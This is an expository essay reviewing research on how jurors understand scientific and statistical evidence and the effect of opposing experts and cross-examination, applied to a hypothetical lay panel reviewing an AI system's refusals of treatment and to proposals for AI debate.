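Interviews with jurors reflect less well on them than their verdicts do. *Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007) describes research by Selvin and Picus, who found that jurors in an asbestos case had misunderstood some of the evidence about how asbestosis develops. Sanders interviewed jurors from a case that depended on toxicology and epidemiology, and concluded that their deliberations did not reflect a full understanding of that evidence, though he thought the defence lawyers' presentation and the judge's instructions might have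 contributed. Laboratory studies, which can test comprehension directly, have also found systematic errors, especially with statistics.

### The dispute over complex cases

People criticized juries long before this research existed. In 1937 Albert Osborn, an examiner of disputed documents who had watched many trials, called the jury a valuable instrument in its proper field but thought that untrained people should never decide certain technical cases. Jerome Frank, a federal judge, objected to juries in ordinary cases too. He wrote in 1950 that one could scarcely imagine a better instrument for achieving "uncertainty, capriciousness, lack of uniformity" and disregard of the legal rules.

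Osborn's more limited complaint became a constitutional argument in the United States, where the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many federal civil cases. In *In re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation* (1980), a federal appeals court accepted that the right to due process could override that guarantee if a case was too complex for jurors to decide rationally. Lawyers call this the complexity exception. Lilly, a legal scholar, argued in 2001 that the exception was especially appropriate for long trials with difficult technical or scientific issues.

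Hans, Vidmar and Lempert, among the jury's main defenders, can cite the agreement studies, Lempert's cases and repeated findings that the strength of the evidence predicts verdicts better than any other factor. This is a strong answer to Frank, since capricious juries would not follow the evidence so closely or agree with judges so often. Because so few of the trials studied were highly technical, it is a weaker answer to Osborn.

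Hans replies to that objection that jurors need only do as well as a judge, because a judge would decide the case if there were no jury. They don't need a scientist's understanding. This seems right for courts, since the complexity exception doesn't help if the judge understands the case no better than the jurors would.

The reply doesn't apply to disputed AI decisions. If the hospital abolished its panel, the refusal would stand or a specialist would review it. Five laypeople as accurate as a typical trial judge could still be much less accurate than the AI system they overruled.

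England and Wales came close to restricting juries much more broadly in 2026. Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts had recommended that a judge and two magistrates replace the jury where the likely sentence was three years or less, and that judges try some complex cases, such as serious fraud, alone. The government also planned to let judges sit alone in many of the less serious cases. The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026) reports that the government abandoned that part on 4 October after a backlash, although nearly 81,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court.

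Ministers kept the proposal for technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases. They also kept a plan to give courts the final say over where a case is heard, which would stop some defendants from insisting on a jury. By November the Courts and Tribunals Bill was in the House of Lords, and JUSTICE, a law reform charity that opposes the restrictions, had prepared a briefing for its report stage.

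The official reason for removing juries from long fraud trials is the personal and financial burden that months-long trials place on jurors, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), and has little to do with competence. Evidence that jurors can follow a fraud case would counter the older claim that such cases are too hard for them, but not the argument about burden. *Juror comprehension and complexity* (2001) disputes that older claim using studies of three very different jury systems. According to its abstract, critics of the jury in commercial fraud trials often take the complexity of those trials for granted.

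Some countries use mixed courts, where laypeople and professional judges decide cases together, instead of a lay jury or a lone judge. Hans, Diamond and colleagues (2024) note in *Judgment by Peers* that Norwegian judges may appoint lay members with relevant expertise in complex cases of economic crime. A hospital could similarly give one of the five seats on its panel to a statistician, who would know what can be concluded from 3 successes in 25 patients.

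## How jurors handle scientific and statistical evidence

If the hospital added a statistician to its panel, the other four members would still have to either follow her reasoning or take it on trust. Jurors face the same choice whenever an expert testifies. Most research on how jurors make that choice uses mock jurors who answered alone, so it describes the views individuals bring to a deliberation, which may differ from the group's verdict.

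### Stories and cues

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors make sense of a trial by turning it into a story. In their story model, a juror builds an account of what happened while the witnesses are still testifying, rather than adding up the evidence for each side. She fills gaps with her knowledge of the world and her sense of how such stories usually go. She readily takes in evidence that fits the account and may disregard evidence that doesn't. Hans points out that jurors sometimes struggle to work out what a statistic implies for their story, so they may give scientific evidence less weight than it deserves.

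In the hospital dispute, the patient's side has the better story. A computer lumped a woman with a rare form of a disease together with thousands of people who had the common form, although three patients like her had improved. The best evidence for the refusal is that the drug helped 4 per cent of 6,000 patients, but that figure has no characters or sequence of events. A panel member could accept it as true and still not use it in reaching a decision.

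The story model is less helpful for explaining how jurors decide whether to believe an expert, so jury researchers borrow from the psychology of persuasion. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) describes two influential theories of persuasion. Both distinguish weighing the content of a message (central or systematic processing) from relying on cues about its source, such as an expert's credentials or fee (peripheral or heuristic processing).

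People weigh the content of an argument only if they are both willing and able to. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) describes a 1981 experiment in which participants heard arguments for making final-year students sit comprehensive exams. When the issue had little relevance to them, they found the arguments much more persuasive if they were attributed to a national commission on higher education rather than a high-school class. When the issue mattered to them, they responded to the quality of the arguments regardless of the source. Willingness also varies from person to person. Salerno and colleagues gave mock jurors two opposing experts, one with sounder research. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called need for cognition) were better at noticing the difference and siding with the stronger expert.

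Cooper and colleagues assumed that jurors take their duty seriously and want to evaluate testimony carefully, but can be unable to do so when it is difficult. They showed 54 adults from around Princeton, New Jersey, a one-hour video of an invented lawsuit in which a worker claimed that PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, had caused his cancer. His employer admitted that he had been exposed to PCBs, so the only question was whether they had caused the cancer. One professor for each side testified on that question.

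The researchers varied the credentials and language of the worker's expert. In some versions he had degrees from prestigious universities, taught at a similar one and had published 45 articles on cancer. In others he had studied at obscure colleges, taught at a large state university and had published much less. In the versions with simple language, he testified that PCBs had caused liver disease in rats, mice and monkeys. In those with complex language, he spoke of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the simple and complex testimony conveyed the same information.

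| Testimony of the worker's expert | Credentials | Mock jurors who found for the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Strong | 91% | 96% |
| Complex | Moderate | 64% | 49% |
| Simple | Strong | 64% | 53% |
| Simple | Moderate | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials helped the expert when his testimony was complex but not when it was simple. The differences in the lower two rows could easily be due to chance.

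The verdicts are weaker evidence than the paper's reported p-value of 0.001 suggests. The top two rows represent about 11 of 12 people and 10 of 16, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide nearly one time in five. The estimates of causation support the prediction better, because they differed by 47 percentage points between two groups that had heard the same complex evidence. The groups who heard complex testimony may have relied on credentials because they couldn't follow it, but this is less certain. Cooper and colleagues tested comprehension with ten true-or-false questions. Participants averaged 7.3 correct answers, with no clear difference between the versions, but guessing would have averaged five.

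Relying on credentials can be reasonable. Salerno and colleagues note that judges tell jurors to consider them, and someone who can't check a toxicologist's claims has some reason to believe the better-qualified witness. A move from 49 to 96 per cent is harder to justify on that basis. It is even harder to justify mock jurors finding the eminent expert much less convincing when he gave the same information in plain language, perhaps because they expected a great scientist to be difficult to understand.

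The Arizona jurors' questions to experts suggest that jurors try to weigh the content of testimony. Cooper's experiment examined what happens when they try and fail. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors who heard complex language were less likely to recognise flaws in the science and relied more on how much the expert was paid and how often he testified.

### Noticing flaws in a study

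A juror who understands all of the testimony still needs to know what makes a study trustworthy. Hans cites survey data in which 60 per cent of American adults could identify the value of a control group and half could recognise a scientific hypothesis.

Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and a colleague, Nunez, tested this in 2009 with people eligible for jury service. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, explain how the experiment worked. In a simulated lawsuit over sexual harassment at work, the plaintiff's expert described a study of whether sexualised advertisements change how men behave towards women. In the sound version, the expert assigned men at random to see either sexualised or ordinary advertisements. A woman who didn't know which they had seen then interviewed them. Other participants got a version with one of three flaws:

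- **Missing control group.** Every man saw the sexualised advertisements, so the expert had nothing to compare their behaviour with.
- **Confound.** One woman interviewed the men who had seen the sexualised advertisements and a different woman interviewed the rest, so any difference in behaviour might have been a response to the interviewer.
- **Experimenter bias.** The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could have affected how she treated him or what she noticed.

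Participants rated the evidence and the expert lower when the study had no control group. Their ratings of the other two flawed studies did not differ reliably from their ratings of the sound one, and none of the flaws changed their verdicts.

McAuliff and Duckworth repeated the test with 223 Californians and a different case, that of a man accused of abusing his stepdaughter. The defence expert had studied whether suggestive questions distort children's memories of a medical check-up. In the version with no control group, every child got suggestive questions. In the confounded version, the neutral questions were all about central details, such as what the medical student did, and the suggestive ones were all about peripheral details, such as the look of the room. In the biased version, the interviewer knew what result the expert predicted. McAuliff and Duckworth also checked whether participants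 noticed the relevant fact about the study they read.

| Version of the study | Participants who noticed the relevant fact | Average rating of the evidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | – | 4.85 |
| Missing control group | 93% | 3.77 |
| Confound | 86% | 4.28 |
| Experimenter bias | 90% | 4.32 |

Again, only the missing control group lowered the ratings by a statistically reliable amount. Nearly everyone who read about the biased interviewer remembered that she knew the predicted result, so inattention cannot explain why ratings didn't reliably fall in that case. Readers apparently didn't see why her knowledge mattered.

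McAuliff and Duckworth conclude that participants were insensitive to the two subtler flaws, but that may be slightly too strong. Each flaw lowered the study's rating by about half a point, roughly half the drop for having no control group. The experiment was likely to detect a medium-sized effect but less likely to detect a small one, so participants may have reacted weakly rather than not at all.

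McAuliff and Duckworth also expected people who couldn't judge a study's methods to rely instead on whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it. They found no sign of this for the confounded and biased studies. When the control group was missing, publication had the opposite effect, and participants thought the defendant more likely to be guilty if his own expert's study had been published. That result appeared on only one measure and may not be robust.

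Trial judges screen scientific evidence to keep bad science from jurors, but they miss the same flaws jurors do. When Kovera and McAuliff gave judges a harassment case, 17 per cent would have admitted the sound study, 11 per cent the one with no control group, 17 per cent the confounded one and 24 per cent the biased one. The differences were not statistically significant. Lawyers did no better, as Kovera recounts in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Of those who read the same materials, 95 per cent said they would try to exclude the testimony, whatever its quality, and they questioned the methods of the sound study as often as those of the flawed ones.

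Judges' screening of scientific evidence may even do some harm if jurors trust it. A 2019 paper in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable* notes that mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence when they saw it in a trial than when they reviewed it outside one. The paper's explanation is that jurors assume a court wouldn't have admitted invalid evidence. If so, they are relying on a check that judges often fail to perform.

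### When better evidence does not change the verdict

Recognising a good study and using it are separate skills. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) asked laypeople to imagine serving on juries in short written cases. In each case a lawyer cited memory research that favoured the suspect. Participants first had to pass a test on a glossary that explained the research terms.

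Participants trusted large samples. In one experiment, their average confidence in the findings rose from 53 to 68 points out of 100 when the study had about 1,000 participants instead of about 10. They gave no extra credit to studies that repeated earlier work or combined the results of many studies, whereas people with doctorates did. They also gave none for preregistration, which means that researchers publish their plan before collecting data so that others can see whether they changed it to get a better result. (The doctorate holders showed no clear preference for preregistered studies either.)

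However, none of these features changed how guilty people thought the suspect was, even among those with doctorates. In both lay experiments, the average guilt rating stayed at about 50 out of 100. Participants with more confidence in the research did not reliably rate the suspect as less guilty.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because even a very good study can show that suggestive questions distort memory in general without showing whether they distorted one witness's memory. The vignettes were also brief, with no opposing argument or discussion. Still, some change in people's judgments would have been reasonable, and other research has found a similar though smaller gap. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, people eligible for jury service could tell strong expert testimony from weak. Strong testimony produced more guilty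 verdicts than the weakest kind, but verdicts did not consistently differ in proportion to the strength of the evidence.

A hospital testing its panel members would therefore need to check both whether they can recognise a good study and whether their decisions change when the evidence changes.

### What a match is worth

Statistical evidence causes its own difficulties for jurors, and DNA is the standard example. When a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, the expert usually reports a random match probability, which is the chance that a person picked at random from a reference group would also match.

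Suppose a person who did not leave the sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it, and 100,000 people other than the suspect could have left it. About 100 of them would match by coincidence. If the true source is certain to match, and nothing else sets the suspect apart from the others, he is one of about 101 people who fit. The chance that he left the sample is therefore about 1 in 101, or 1 per cent.

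A juror commits the *prosecutor's fallacy* if she reasons that a 0.1 per cent chance of a random DNA match means a 99.9 per cent chance that the suspect is guilty. The 0.1 per cent is the probability that someone who didn't leave the sample would match. She needs the probability that someone who matches didn't leave it, and she can't work that out without considering how many other people might have left it. Even the correct probability would not settle guilt, because a person can leave DNA somewhere innocently.

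The *defence fallacy* is the opposite mistake, in which a lawyer argues that the jury should ignore the DNA because 100 other people would match too. Before the test, the suspect was one of 100,001 possible sources, and afterwards he is one of about 101. The match has made him nearly 1,000 times as likely to be the source, which is very strong evidence, though not enough by itself.

The correct method is to combine the match with everything else. In terms of odds, the rule (a form of Bayes' theorem) is:

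odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is 1,000, because a match is certain if the suspect is the source and has a 1 in 1,000 chance if he isn't. Odds of 1 to 100,000 become 1 to 100, which is about a 1 per cent chance that he is the source. If other evidence shows that the sample came from one of eleven people in a locked building, including the suspect, the odds are 1 to 10 before the match. The same match then raises them to 100 to 1, which is about a 99 per cent chance.

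Jurors must also allow for mistakes in the laboratory. Hans describes a mock jury study by Schklar and Diamond in which participants gave a DNA match more or less weight depending on their prior beliefs about laboratory error and deliberate tampering. Such adjustments can be reasonable. If a laboratory wrongly reported a match once in every 500 comparisons, the chance of a false match in the example would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in 1,000, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 1,000 to about 333. If the random match probability were one in a billion, laboratory error would account for nearly all of the chance of a false match.

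Mock jurors respond to the size of the random match probability, but also to how the expert phrases it (a framing effect). According to Hans, people find a match more impressive when the probability is given as 0.001 than as the equivalent 1 in 1,000. They may be comparing 0.001 with the 1 in "1 in 1,000" and neglecting the 1,000. In an experiment by Ellen Peters and colleagues on the risk of releasing a psychiatric patient, people who were poor with numbers were less likely to recognise that "10 out of 100" and "10%" meant the same thing. Avoiding numbers doesn't solve the problem, because jurors seem to distinguish strong cases from weak ones better when probabilities are given as numbers than when they are put into words.

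In *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony*, Eldridge complains that forensic scientists and statisticians have argued over the most accurate way to present evidence while often losing sight of what jurors understand. Eldridge describes the psychological research on juror understanding as extensive but incomplete. A misleading presentation may be easier to correct than an accurate but incomprehensible one, since a lawyer can point out that 1 in 10 equals 10 in 100.

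Jurors can give numbers too little weight, although some judges have worried that numbers will overwhelm them. This error is harder to notice than the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose a juror in the locked-building case begins with odds of 1 to 10 that the suspect is the source and, after hearing about the match, raises the probability to 60 per cent. She may feel that she has changed her mind a great deal, but she has multiplied the odds by only 15 when she should have multiplied them by 1,000. Hans concludes that juries may give probabilistic evidence too much weight on some occasions and too little on others, so a general warning to be more cautious about statistics would make some jurors' judgments less accurate.

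Legal training does not seem to prevent these errors either. *A plan for systematic reviews for high-need areas in forensic science* cites research in which advanced law students and trainee judges were prone to misread the statistics in DNA evidence.

### What jurors believe beforehand

Before they hear any testimony, jurors already have opinions about science and about how a case should end, and these can add to the difficulties caused by their limited knowledge.

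Hans, Kaye and colleagues studied jurors' attitudes to science in a mock trial involving mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. The prosecution's sample came from hairs in the suspect's sweatshirt, and two experts disagreed about it on video. Mock jurors who had more reservations about science assessed the evidence less accurately, as did those who feared the sample was contaminated. Enthusiasm about the promise of science made no difference to how well jurors understood the evidence.

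Hans and colleagues measured jurors' distrust of science but didn't change it, so their study can't show whether distrust reduces understanding. They expected sceptical jurors to be less motivated to understand the evidence, but the link could run the other way, since people who have always found science confusing may come to distrust it. Education may also explain part of the link. Surveys find less confidence in science among Americans with less schooling, and mock jurors with less schooling understood less of the DNA evidence before they deliberated, though discussion later helped them most.

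The second kind of opinion produces *motivated reasoning*, in which people evaluate evidence in ways that support the outcome they favour. The speeding driver whom people blamed more when he was hiding cocaine is one example. In another experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty detailed descriptions of two studies, one finding that the penalty deterred crime and the other finding that it didn't. Each group was more convinced by the study that supported its view, and after reading both, the two groups disagreed more than before.

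This bias is a serious problem for any procedure that relies on presenting both sides. A panel member who starts with a firm view may become more confident after hearing a balanced exchange, because she accepts the good arguments on her own side and finds fault with the others. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this. Hans describes a study in which law students and state court judges also gave higher ratings to research on capital punishment when its results matched their attitudes. In another study, people who knew more about science were more biased in evaluating information about climate change, possibly because they were better at finding reasons to reject what they disliked.

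Most of this evidence comes from topics on which people already had strong opinions. Few people have a strong opinion about whether one subtype of a disease responds to a drug, so the hospital's panel may be less biased on the medical question. The risk of bias is greater if members want to punish a hospital for letting a computer refuse treatment, or sympathise with the patient so strongly that they look for reasons to help her.

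### Evidence about an AI system

These experiments used evidence about DNA, toxic chemicals and human memory. Applying their results to evidence about an AI system is an inference, but jurors seem likely to make the same errors where the reasoning is the same.

A hospital would probably defend its system with a validation study, which tests the system's decisions against what happened to real patients. Suppose the developer reports that 30 per cent of treated patients benefited after the hospital adopted the system. The panel may well notice a missing control group if the study has no comparison with patients whom doctors selected before. If the hospital started using a better dose of the drug in the same month, the study has a confound. If the doctors who recorded each patient's progress knew what the system had predicted, it has experimenter bias. The panel might remember the new dose and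 the doctors' knowledge of the predictions but attach little importance to either. An opposing advocate could explain why they matter, but opposing experts in court have only sometimes helped jurors to see such flaws.

Error rates can lead panel members into the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose the system wrongly refuses only 5 per cent of the patients who qualify for the drug, and correctly refuses 90 per cent of those who don't. A panel member might conclude that any given refusal has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. But if 800 of every 1,000 applicants qualify, the system wrongly refuses 40 people and rightly refuses 180, so 18 per cent of its refusals are wrong. If only 100 qualify, it wrongly refuses 5 and rightly refuses 810, so 0.6 per cent are wrong. The counterpart of the defence fallacy is to argue that the panel should disregard the system's decision because the system sometimes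 makes mistakes. Putting a judge in charge of the panel might not help much. McAuliff and Duckworth cite a national survey in which only 4 per cent of state court judges sufficiently understood what an error rate was.

Probability scores are probably the hardest of the three to interpret. If the system gives the patient a score of 0.04, the panel may take it as a fact about her. At best it means that about 4 in 100 patients with that score benefited. Statisticians call such scores calibrated. A developer could truthfully tell the panel that the system's scores are well calibrated overall, but that would barely help it decide this dispute. At a 4 per cent rate, the drug should have helped 1 of the 25 earlier patients with her subtype, but it helped 3. Two extra successes among 6,000 patients would not visibly change the system's overall calibration, even if the scores were badly wrong for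 everyone with her subtype.

Wiechert's results suggest that the panel would also find the evidence from the 6,000 patients more convincing than the evidence from the 25, even though most of the 6,000 had a different form of the disease.

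## What opposing experts, cross-examination and lawyers change

The AI system attacking the refusal could tell the panel why the 6,000 patients are a poor guide to this patient's chances. Trials and AI debates both depend on replies like this. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told trial judges to screen scientific evidence for reliability but accepted that some bad science might still reach juries. The Court called cross-examination, contrary evidence and instruction on the burden of proof "the traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence" (quoted in *Evaluating ‘Split Testimony’*, 2011).

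Irving and colleagues' proposal for AI debate has a similar premise. If each side gains by finding the other's mistakes, the flaws in the weaker case should come out. But the panel's members must still be able to tell whether an opponent has pointed to a real flaw or made a false accusation.

### Sensitisation and general scepticism

Suppose mock jurors rate a sound study at 5 out of 7 and a flawed one at 4. An opposing expert then criticises whichever study they heard about. Ideally, the criticism produces *sensitisation*, in which jurors become better at telling sound evidence from flawed evidence. The flawed study might fall to 2 while the sound one stays at 5. The criticism may instead produce *general scepticism*, in which jurors trust all expert evidence less, so the sound study falls to 4 and the flawed one to 3. Or it may have no effect. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions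 to Eyewitness Error* (Wise, Sartori and colleagues, 2014) describes the same three possibilities for experts who testify about eyewitness memory.

Researchers can tell sensitisation from general scepticism only if they vary the quality of the evidence as well as the opposition. If every participant hears about a flawed study, the two look the same because both lower participants' ratings of it.

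General scepticism and sensitisation would affect the hospital's panel very differently. General scepticism about the AI system lowers the panel's threshold for overturning its decisions. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, a panel that is right 70 per cent of the time could become suspicious enough to catch 90 per cent of wrong refusals, but it would then also overturn about 59 per cent of the right ones. Sensitisation moves the two bell curves apart, so the panel can catch more wrong refusals without overturning more right ones.

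Sensitisation seems to be the rarer result. Wise and colleagues cite a review of 12 early experiments on eyewitness experts, 10 of which found that the expert made jurors more sceptical. Only two of the eight experiments that could test for sensitisation found it. In a later experiment by Martire and Kemp, participants seemed to understand what the expert told them about the link between a witness's confidence and accuracy, but didn't use it when they judged the witness. Research on confessions has found something similar. *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors’ Perceptions* describes an experiment in which mock jurors who heard an expert on false confessions convicted less often, whether or not the interrogators had used false evidence to get the confession. Several other experiments found that such experts made no difference to verdicts.

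General scepticism can still reduce errors if jurors start out too trusting. The American Psychological Association estimates that about one eyewitness in three makes a mistaken identification, so a juror who believed every confident witness would probably benefit from some doubt. The same doubt would do harm if directed at a source that is nearly always right.

### What cross-examination adds

In cross-examination, a lawyer questions the other side's witness to expose weaknesses in the testimony. Wise and colleagues list three conditions for this to work against mistaken eyewitnesses. The lawyer must know the weakness, the jurors must understand why it matters, and they must be able to apply that knowledge to the case. The same conditions seem to apply to scientific evidence.

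In 1999, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert tested cross-examination on undergraduates acting as jurors in a workplace sexual harassment case. They varied the construct validity of the expert's research, meaning how well it measured what it was supposed to measure. A drug study would have poor construct validity if it was meant to measure whether a disease had receded but recorded only whether patients felt better. Hans reports that cross-examination did not make the students more sensitive to the quality of the research.

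Kovera's article for the Association for Psychological Science summarises later experiments, which had mixed results. A scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors recognise that a study had no control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable. A missing control group was also the only flaw for which McAuliff's mock jurors reliably marked a study down, so cross-examination may help most with the flaws jurors find easiest to understand.

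Experiments on firearms evidence have also produced different results. Firearms examiners compare marks on fired ammunition to decide whether it came from a particular gun. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, found that cross-examining the examiner did not affect verdicts. Mock jurors convicted less often only when the examiner gave a much weaker conclusion, that he could not exclude the defendant's gun. But Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper (2025), in *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence*, found that a cross-examination citing criticism of firearms evidence made jurors less certain. Their certainty did not recover when the expert's own side questioned him again and pointed out that courts routinely admit such evidence. Both findings can be true, since a juror can become less certain without changing her verdict.

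Salerno and colleagues' experiment with two opposing experts provides the best evidence that cross-examination can sensitise jurors. It had 192 students in 32 six-person juries. In the mock case, a worker claimed that chemicals at his workplace had caused his colon cancer. One expert had done a sound study on rats and the other a poor one. Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, fees and how often they testified. Half the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the poor study, which had no control group, used an unrealistic method to give the rats the chemical and had not been peer reviewed.

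Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, before and after deliberating:

| What the cross-examination covered | Strong expert, before → after | Weak expert, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials, fees and past testimony only | 4.64 → 4.76 | 4.88 → 4.36 |
| The same, plus flaws in the weak study | 4.52 → 5.07 | 4.45 → 3.52 |

After deliberating, jurors who had heard about the flaws trusted the weak expert less and the strong expert more, so they had become more sensitive to the quality of the evidence without becoming more sceptical of experts in general. Before deliberating, they had rated the two experts almost equally, so the cross-examination alone had done little to help them tell the two apart. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the better study supported, even though half had heard about the flaws. The rest chose the other verdict or failed to agree.

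The experiment was also easier for jurors than a trial would be. Only the weak expert faced criticism of his methods, so jurors who believed it moved towards the right answer. In court, the other lawyer would probably have criticised the sound study too, since lawyers in Kovera's research questioned sound and flawed methods equally often. The hospital's panel would hear criticism in every disputed refusal, and some of the plausible criticisms would be wrong. Salerno's results suggest that jurors can use a true criticism but don't show whether they can tell it from a false one.

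### What an opposing expert adds

In 2008, Levett and Kovera tested the effect of opposing experts with a design that could distinguish sensitisation from general scepticism. They gave community members a written trial in which a defence expert presented either sound or flawed research. Some participants read no reply, while others read testimony from a prosecution expert who either did or did not criticise the defence expert's methods.

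Hans reports that hearing an opposing expert made participants more sceptical of expert testimony, even when the defence expert's research was sound. Participants who heard one also returned more guilty verdicts, regardless of the quality of the research and of whether the opposing expert discussed it. Participants recognised that the sound research was better than the flawed research, but hearing an opposing expert did not make them better at telling the two apart. Levett acknowledges in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* that jurors may be unable to evaluate an expert's methods even when an opposing expert addresses them.

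Kovera's explanation is that the disagreement made jurors doubt whether other scientists accepted the research, so they doubted both experts. Doubting both would make sense if experts disagreed only when a question was open. But a litigant with enough money can often find an expert who disagrees, and an AI debate with assigned sides always contains a disagreement. The hospital's panel should therefore infer nothing from the mere fact that one system opposes the refusal.

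If jurors distrust both experts equally, they fall back on what they already believed. A panel that presumed the AI system was right would then uphold most refusals, while one that sympathised with the patient would overturn most of them. Jones and Kovera found an exception in 2015. An opposing expert helped jurors distinguish reliable from unreliable evidence by using a visual demonstration to show them the flaws in a study and explain how those flaws undermined its conclusions.

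Opposing experts have looked more successful in research on forensic evidence. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 adults eligible for jury service a mock robbery trial and varied what they heard about fingerprints. In three versions, a defence expert answered the prosecution's fingerprint examiner. One explained the general risk of error in comparing prints. Another had examined the print and found its quality too poor for a comparison. A third had concluded that the defendant could not have left it. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary by the forensic statistics centre that funded the research, gives the share who voted to convict:

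| Fingerprint evidence | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Prosecution expert, and a defence expert on the general risk of error | 58% |
| Prosecution expert, and a defence expert who found the print unusable | 38% |
| Prosecution expert, and a defence expert who excluded the defendant | 32% |

The prosecution's expert raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points. The general account of error removed about a third of that increase, the finding that the print was unusable removed nearly three-quarters, and the exclusion removed about 85 per cent. The last two groups still convicted more often than people who had heard no fingerprint evidence. According to CSAFE, Mitchell considered the fingerprint evidence completely neutralised in those two cases, which slightly overstates the result.

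The effect also depended on which mistake jurors feared more. After hearing that the print was unusable, people who thought false acquittals were worse than false convictions still put the chance of guilt at 69 per cent on average, compared with about 55 per cent for the others. When the defence expert excluded the defendant as the source of the print, all the groups gave estimates close to 50 per cent. A member of the hospital's panel who worried more about wasting an expensive drug might similarly discount criticism of the refusal unless it was very direct.

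*The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony* (Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich, 2024) extended this research to firearms evidence. The defence experts were either examiners who reached a different conclusion about the gun or research scientists who testified about the scientific foundations and limits of firearms examination. Most participants convicted when they heard only the prosecution's examiner, but significantly fewer convicted when the defence called an expert. Participants who heard a defence expert also rated firearms examination as less reliable, both in that case and in general.

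### Why the results differ

Mitchell and Garrett's fingerprint experiment and Levett and Kovera's experiment conflict less than Hans's contrast between them suggests. In both, opposing experts reduced the first expert's influence. Levett and Kovera also varied the quality of the first expert's research and found that jurors discounted sound and flawed testimony alike. Mitchell and Garrett's prosecution expert always presented the same evidence, so the fall in convictions from 76 to 32 per cent could reflect either sensitisation or general scepticism.

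Some fingerprint rebuttals worked much better than others, possibly because jurors find conclusions about the case easier to use than general information. An expert who testifies that the print isn't the defendant's tells jurors what to conclude, while one who testifies that examiners sometimes make mistakes leaves them to decide whether this examiner made one. This would fit Martire and Kemp's finding that people understood an expert's general point without applying it. It would also explain why a demonstration helped in Jones and Kovera's experiment, since the expert showed jurors how the flaws affected the conclusion.

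However, the more specific rebuttals were also stronger evidence. If examiners wrongly report a match once in 100 comparisons, a juror who learns this should still treat a reported match as good evidence. But if a second examiner looks at the same print and excludes the defendant, one of the two examiners must be wrong in this case. Jurors who changed their minds more in response to the second examiner may have been reasoning well.

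The firearms results suggest that specificity isn't the only thing that matters. Hans reports that a defence witness who described research on the limitations of firearms examination reduced the examiner's influence, although that testimony was also general. Jurors' prior trust in the evidence probably matters too. CSAFE notes that the public typically believes fingerprint experts are infallible, so an opposing expert has a lot of trust to overcome.

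### Neutralising an expert is not the same as finding the truth

Mitchell and Garrett's mock jurors could not be right or wrong, because the robbery was fictional. Suppose 1,000 real defendants faced the same testimony and 900 of them were guilty. If jurors convicted 76 per cent of both the guilty and the innocent, they would convict 76 innocent people and acquit 216 guilty ones, making 292 errors. If a defence expert excluded every defendant as the source of the print, and jurors convicted 32 per cent of each group, they would convict 32 innocent people and acquit 612 guilty ones, raising the total to 644 errors.

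Someone who agreed with Blackstone that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would still slightly prefer the second result, because it has 44 fewer wrongful convictions and 396 more wrongful acquittals. That preference depends entirely on how much worse one error is than the other. The jurors would be no better at distinguishing the innocent from the guilty, and the court could have got the same result by telling them to convict less often.

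Real trials are more informative than this example because real defence experts don't exclude every defendant. An honest examiner who finds that a print matches the defendant will not testify that it doesn't, so the defence may have nobody to call. The jury therefore learns something from the fact that a defence expert testifies at all. An AI system assigned to attack every refusal will always object, so a panel learns nothing from the fact that it does. Its objections are informative only if they tend to be weaker when the refusal is right and the panel can recognise that they are weaker.

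### What better lawyers achieve

Comparing the results of good and bad lawyers is difficult because wealthier clients can hire better lawyers and may also have different cases. Assigning lawyers at random avoids this problem, and a few American courts have come close to doing so.

Anderson and Heaton's *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012) studied 3,157 people charged with murder in Philadelphia between 1994 and 2005 who could not afford a lawyer. A clerk assigned every fifth defendant to the public defender's office, whose lawyers were on salary. The court appointed private lawyers for the others. The city paid each private lawyer a flat preparation fee of $1,333 if the case ended before trial or $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. These private lawyers therefore earned nothing extra for preparing more thoroughly.

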